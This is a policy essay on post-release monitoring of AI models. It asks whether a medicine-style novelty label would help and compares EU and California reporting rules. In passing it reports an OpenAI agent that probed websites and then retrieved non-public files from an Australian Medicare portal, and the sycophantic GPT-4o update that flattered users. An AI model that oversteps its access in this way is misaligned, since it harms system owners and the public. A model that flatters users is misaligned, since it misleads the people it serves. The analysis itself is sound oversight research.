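| Reports from the public | Companies that sign the Code agree to make reporting easier for users and others | The Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for the public to report |
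| Power to act | The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers |

Under the Code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Neither these deadlines nor California's depend on how long ago the model was released.

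Both sets of rules have a much higher threshold than the black triangle, which invites reports of any suspected side effect. Williams and Scurrell cite high legal thresholds as one reason that known incidents understate the true number. In the EU, bad advice about medication from the updated GPT-4o would count as a serious incident only if it seriously harmed someone's health. Under SB 53, a death from such advice would probably not qualify, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A novelty label would be most useful for the complaints that come before a serious incident, but neither law requires companies to report them.

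SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must include a way to contact the developer. This trigger is much like the one in a black triangle scheme for AI, and the contact details provide a basic reporting channel. But those details appear in a document on the company's website that few users are likely to read, and the law does not require the company to ask users for reports.

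The EU Code instead bases outside scrutiny on how much a model resembles earlier ones. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release to look for serious risks. A company need not do this for a risk on which the model is at least as safe as a similar model it has already assessed. In effect, an unfamiliar model gets more outside scrutiny than a familiar one, which is close to the reasoning behind the triangle. Unfamiliarity could also be a better trigger than a release date, since a model with a new name may have changed only slightly. However, specialists carry out the extra scrutiny, and ordinary users would not know about it.

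The EU rules also temporarily favour older models. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the AI Act, while newer models must comply from release. This is a transitional arrangement for the industry and is unrelated to how little people know about a new model.

### How a label differs from a staged release

A novelty label would be a request for everyone who uses the model to watch for problems. It would leave access unchanged, unlike a staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and to more people later.

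Anthropic chose a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it to selected organisations to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said it restricted access because of the model's unusual skill at exploiting software flaws, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

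A label would have been a poor substitute for that restriction, because Anthropic had already identified the danger and a single malicious user could have done great damage. Someone who uses a model to break into computers has no reason to report it, and a report from the victim would come too late. Reporting works better for harms that developers have not foreseen, that affect people one at a time and that those people can recognise.

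The restricted period could not replace a label either. Williams and Scurrell regard Project Glasswing as proof that continuous outside testing is feasible, but note that it involved a few security-focused organisations and no experts in medicine or child development. Security engineers looking for software flaws would learn little about how the model answers a teenager in distress or a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine. Such users gained access with the public release in June, so a six-month novelty label would have run from then until December.

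## Whether the comparison with medicines holds

The argument for a novelty label has seven premises:

1. Testing before release misses some harms.
2. People understand newer models less well than older ones.
3. The model stays the same while people watch it.
4. Users can recognise a harm and trace it to the model.
5. Someone can pool the reports, relate them to exposure and act on them.
6. A label changes what people report.
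7. By the end of the watch period, people understand the model better.

There is good evidence that testing misses harms. The argument is weakest on whether users can trace a harm to a model and whether a label would make them report more. A scheme that failed on either point would collect few extra reports.

### What testing misses

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before its full release seemed to like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

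One could see this as an ordinary gap in testing, which OpenAI then set out to close. Testing a model is much cheaper than running a clinical trial, because a developer can simulate tens of thousands of conversations by computer. But simulations reveal only the harms that testers thought to look for, in situations they thought to simulate, and developers cannot observe realistic use until the model is public. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that risks depend on how people use a model and which tools they connect to it, so developers cannot fully predict them from information gathered before release.

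It is less clear that people understand old models better than new ones. A new version may share most of its predecessor's design and have gone through better tests. But developers can misjudge how much a change matters. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

Knowledge of an old model can also go out of date as people find new uses for it. OpenAI noted that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. British regulators could put the triangle back on an old medicine if it had a new use, but a label tied only to a model's release date would not return when the model's uses changed.

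### A product that keeps changing

A medicine's active substance is the same five years after launch as on the first day, so regulators can combine reports from different years. In contrast, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of launching it in ChatGPT. A six-month label applied at launch in May 2024 would have come off in November, five months before the update that made the model sycophantic.

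The model also changed during the episode. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A user who complained on Tuesday could have been describing any of three versions. An agency could make sense of such complaints only if each report automatically recorded the exact version.

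User complaints still helped OpenAI notice the problem. The company monitored early use over the weekend, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. A sudden change can make a fault easier to spot, because complaints jump just after a known date. Frequent updates are a bigger problem for studying rare harms, because evidence about them accumulates slowly and investigators cannot assume that reports about one version apply to the next.

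### Tracing a harm to the model

A patient who takes a medicine gets the leaflet and is usually the one who suffers any side effect, but an AI model can harm someone who has never used it and would never see its label.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to describe a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 the agent got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there saw the message the next day, twelve weeks after the breach.

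SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government about the hack. He also said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

Some security researchers doubt that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. Documents released later weaken that doubt, because OpenAI's email described a security vulnerability and the agency confirmed that one existed. Either way, the published timeline records no alarm at the agency before the email arrived.

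A novelty label would not have covered this agent because, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company was using it for internal training and evaluation. But a released agent could do the same thing, and the website's owners would see only a visitor. Outsiders can sometimes trace such visits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to link attempts on other websites in May and June to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. This tracing required specialists, who published their findings in September.

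Harm from a conversation is in one respect easier to trace than harm from a medicine, because the user has a transcript investigators can examine. But the user may not recognise the harm, even when others do. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit threads from around the time of the GPT-4o update about people who had severe mental health crises, apparently caused by ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been developing for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. Someone who has come to believe a chatbot's delusions is unlikely to report the harm, although a partner or parent might.

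Sycophancy is a milder case of the same problem, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks training its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy.

An invented example shows how few harms might lead to a report:

| Step | Share who reach it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Use the new model | – | 1,000,000 |
| Suffer a particular harm | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
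| Notice the harm | Half | 50 |
| Blame the model | A tenth | 5 |
| Report it | A tenth | 0.5 |

On average, the agency can expect half a report. If people report independently, it has about a 39% chance of receiving at least one. A label that doubled the share of people who report would raise the expected number to one and the chance of receiving at least one to 63%. Three or more reports might look like a pattern, and the chance of receiving that many would rise from about 1% to 8%.

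A label might lead to more reports if it also made people think of the model as a possible cause. In the example, raising the share of people who blame the model from a tenth to a half would produce 2.5 expected reports, which is more than would come from doubling the reporting rate. The label should therefore help people recognise when the model may have caused a problem, as well as ask them to report it.

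The number of users matters even more. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Without a label, that many users would send 250 reports at the same rates. A label would probably matter most for models with fewer users. With 10 million users, it would raise the expected number of reports from five to ten.

### Pooling reports and measuring use

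How an agency handles reports affects whether they lead to action. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted. Officials who run the vaccine reporting system instead look for patterns across reports.

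Even the vaccine system can be slow to show who is at risk. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, but only later analysis of the reports suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. An AI agency would likewise need some information about who reports problems and who uses the model.

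AI developers that run their own models can measure exposure much more exactly than drug regulators, who have to estimate it. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies for the number of users, the volume of use and the purposes of requests. Companies may resist because these figures could help competitors. The number of users is also a rough measure of exposure, since one person may ask for one recipe while another talks to the chatbot for hours every day.

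Many people use a model through another company's product. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that used GPT-4. The app's developer receives the usage data, and users may not know which model they are talking to. A label would work in such a product only if the app displayed it and attached the model's name to each report.

### Usage logs as a substitute

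Developers could also search their conversation logs for signs of harm. Anthropic's Clio system, which Dai and colleagues describe, groups transcripts of conversations with Claude and has Claude label each group. In the invented example, complete logs would include the conversations of all 100 people who suffered the harm, whereas the agency could expect half a report on average. The Medicare case also supports searching logs, because OpenAI found the breach by reviewing past runs.

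Chatbot logs don't record what people do after a conversation. If someone stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital, the log may contain only the advice. A relative could report what happened, and investigators could then search the logs for similar advice and estimate how common it was.

Searching logs also intrudes on privacy. Stein and colleagues point out that users expect their conversations to be private and may include personal information in them. They suggest asking users to donate their data or using techniques that protect users' identities. Customers already care how long companies keep their data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the complaints the company had tried to address.

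A developer that searches its own logs also has a conflict of interest, because it decides what counts as harm and whom to tell. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident four weeks before it emailed the agency. An outside body could check the logs, but it would need funding and a right of access.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot observe conversations with copies that people run on their own computers, so reports from users may be the best evidence available. But anyone who runs a copy can remove the label, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

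### Whether people would heed the label

The studies of the black triangle did not establish that it increases reporting in general, but they could not rule out a useful effect. The GPT-4o case does not settle whether a label would increase reporting for AI, because people complained about that update without a label or even an announcement. The case is better evidence for listening to users than for marking new models.

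Frequent releases would also make the label easy to ignore. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). If each version carried the label for six months, someone who always switched to the newest would see it continuously from June 2026 until at least May 2027.

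A label reserved for larger changes could miss updates like GPT-4o's. An agency could instead ask users for reports at particular moments, such as after the model has given medical advice. Users would then see the request less often, and when it was more relevant.

People might also read the label as a warning, as many respondents to EMA's survey did with the black triangle. This mistake may do less harm with a chatbot than with a medicine, because a wary user may check an answer elsewhere. But some users might switch to an older, less safe model.

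People could also mistake the label for official approval. A medicine with a black triangle has a regulator's authorisation, but neither the EU nor California requires one for general-purpose models, so a government symbol beside a model's name could suggest an inspection that never took place. The label could state that no authority has approved the model, but more people might then take it as a warning. Tests with users could show which wording causes fewer mistakes.

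### Five years against five months

New medicines keep the triangle for five years, about twelve times the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, Anthropic would release about two dozen further versions in five years. Even a six-month label on Fable 5 would have expired a month after Fable 5.2 arrived. Vonk reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after release under a US government directive, so the public had less time with it than the dates suggest. Investigators could therefore finish studying a model just as most people stopped using it.

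Lessons from monitoring one model may still apply to later models. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which could protect users of every later version. Some users also keep using old models, especially ones with public weights.

Some harms can also become apparent much faster with a popular model than with a medicine. If a harm arises in a single conversation and affects 1 in 100,000 users each week, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users would produce 5,000 cases in its first week. But a slow harm, such as dependence on a chatbot, takes just as long to develop however many users there are. To detect slow harms, researchers would have to follow the same people as they moved from one version of the model to the next.

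### Catastrophes and deliberate misuse

Counting reports works best for moderate harms that happen often, because early cases reveal a pattern and the developer can correct the model before many more people suffer. A single catastrophe does most of its damage before anyone can report it.

A lack of reports is also weak evidence against such a risk. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, it would still have a 99% chance of going ten years without one. A clean record would therefore barely distinguish it from a model that carried no such risk.

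Deliberate misuse is a further problem because the rule of three assumes independent cases and a constant probability of harm. An attacker who finds a way around a model's safeguards can reuse the method and share it with others, so the risk can rise suddenly after months without trouble. The victims may not know that a model was involved. Stein and colleagues add that collecting information about misuse could help other attackers, so an agency might have to keep some reports confidential.

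Smaller incidents may sometimes warn of a larger one. The records that Transluce examined show agents probing other websites in May, before the Medicare breach in June. Pooled reports of such near misses might have prompted someone to investigate sooner. But the reports would have had to come from people who run websites, and they would not see a label meant for the model's users.

Developers need to look for catastrophic risks and misuse before release. In 2025, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch already dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The GPT-4o update instead failed in ordinary conversations, where users could see the fault and had reason to complain.
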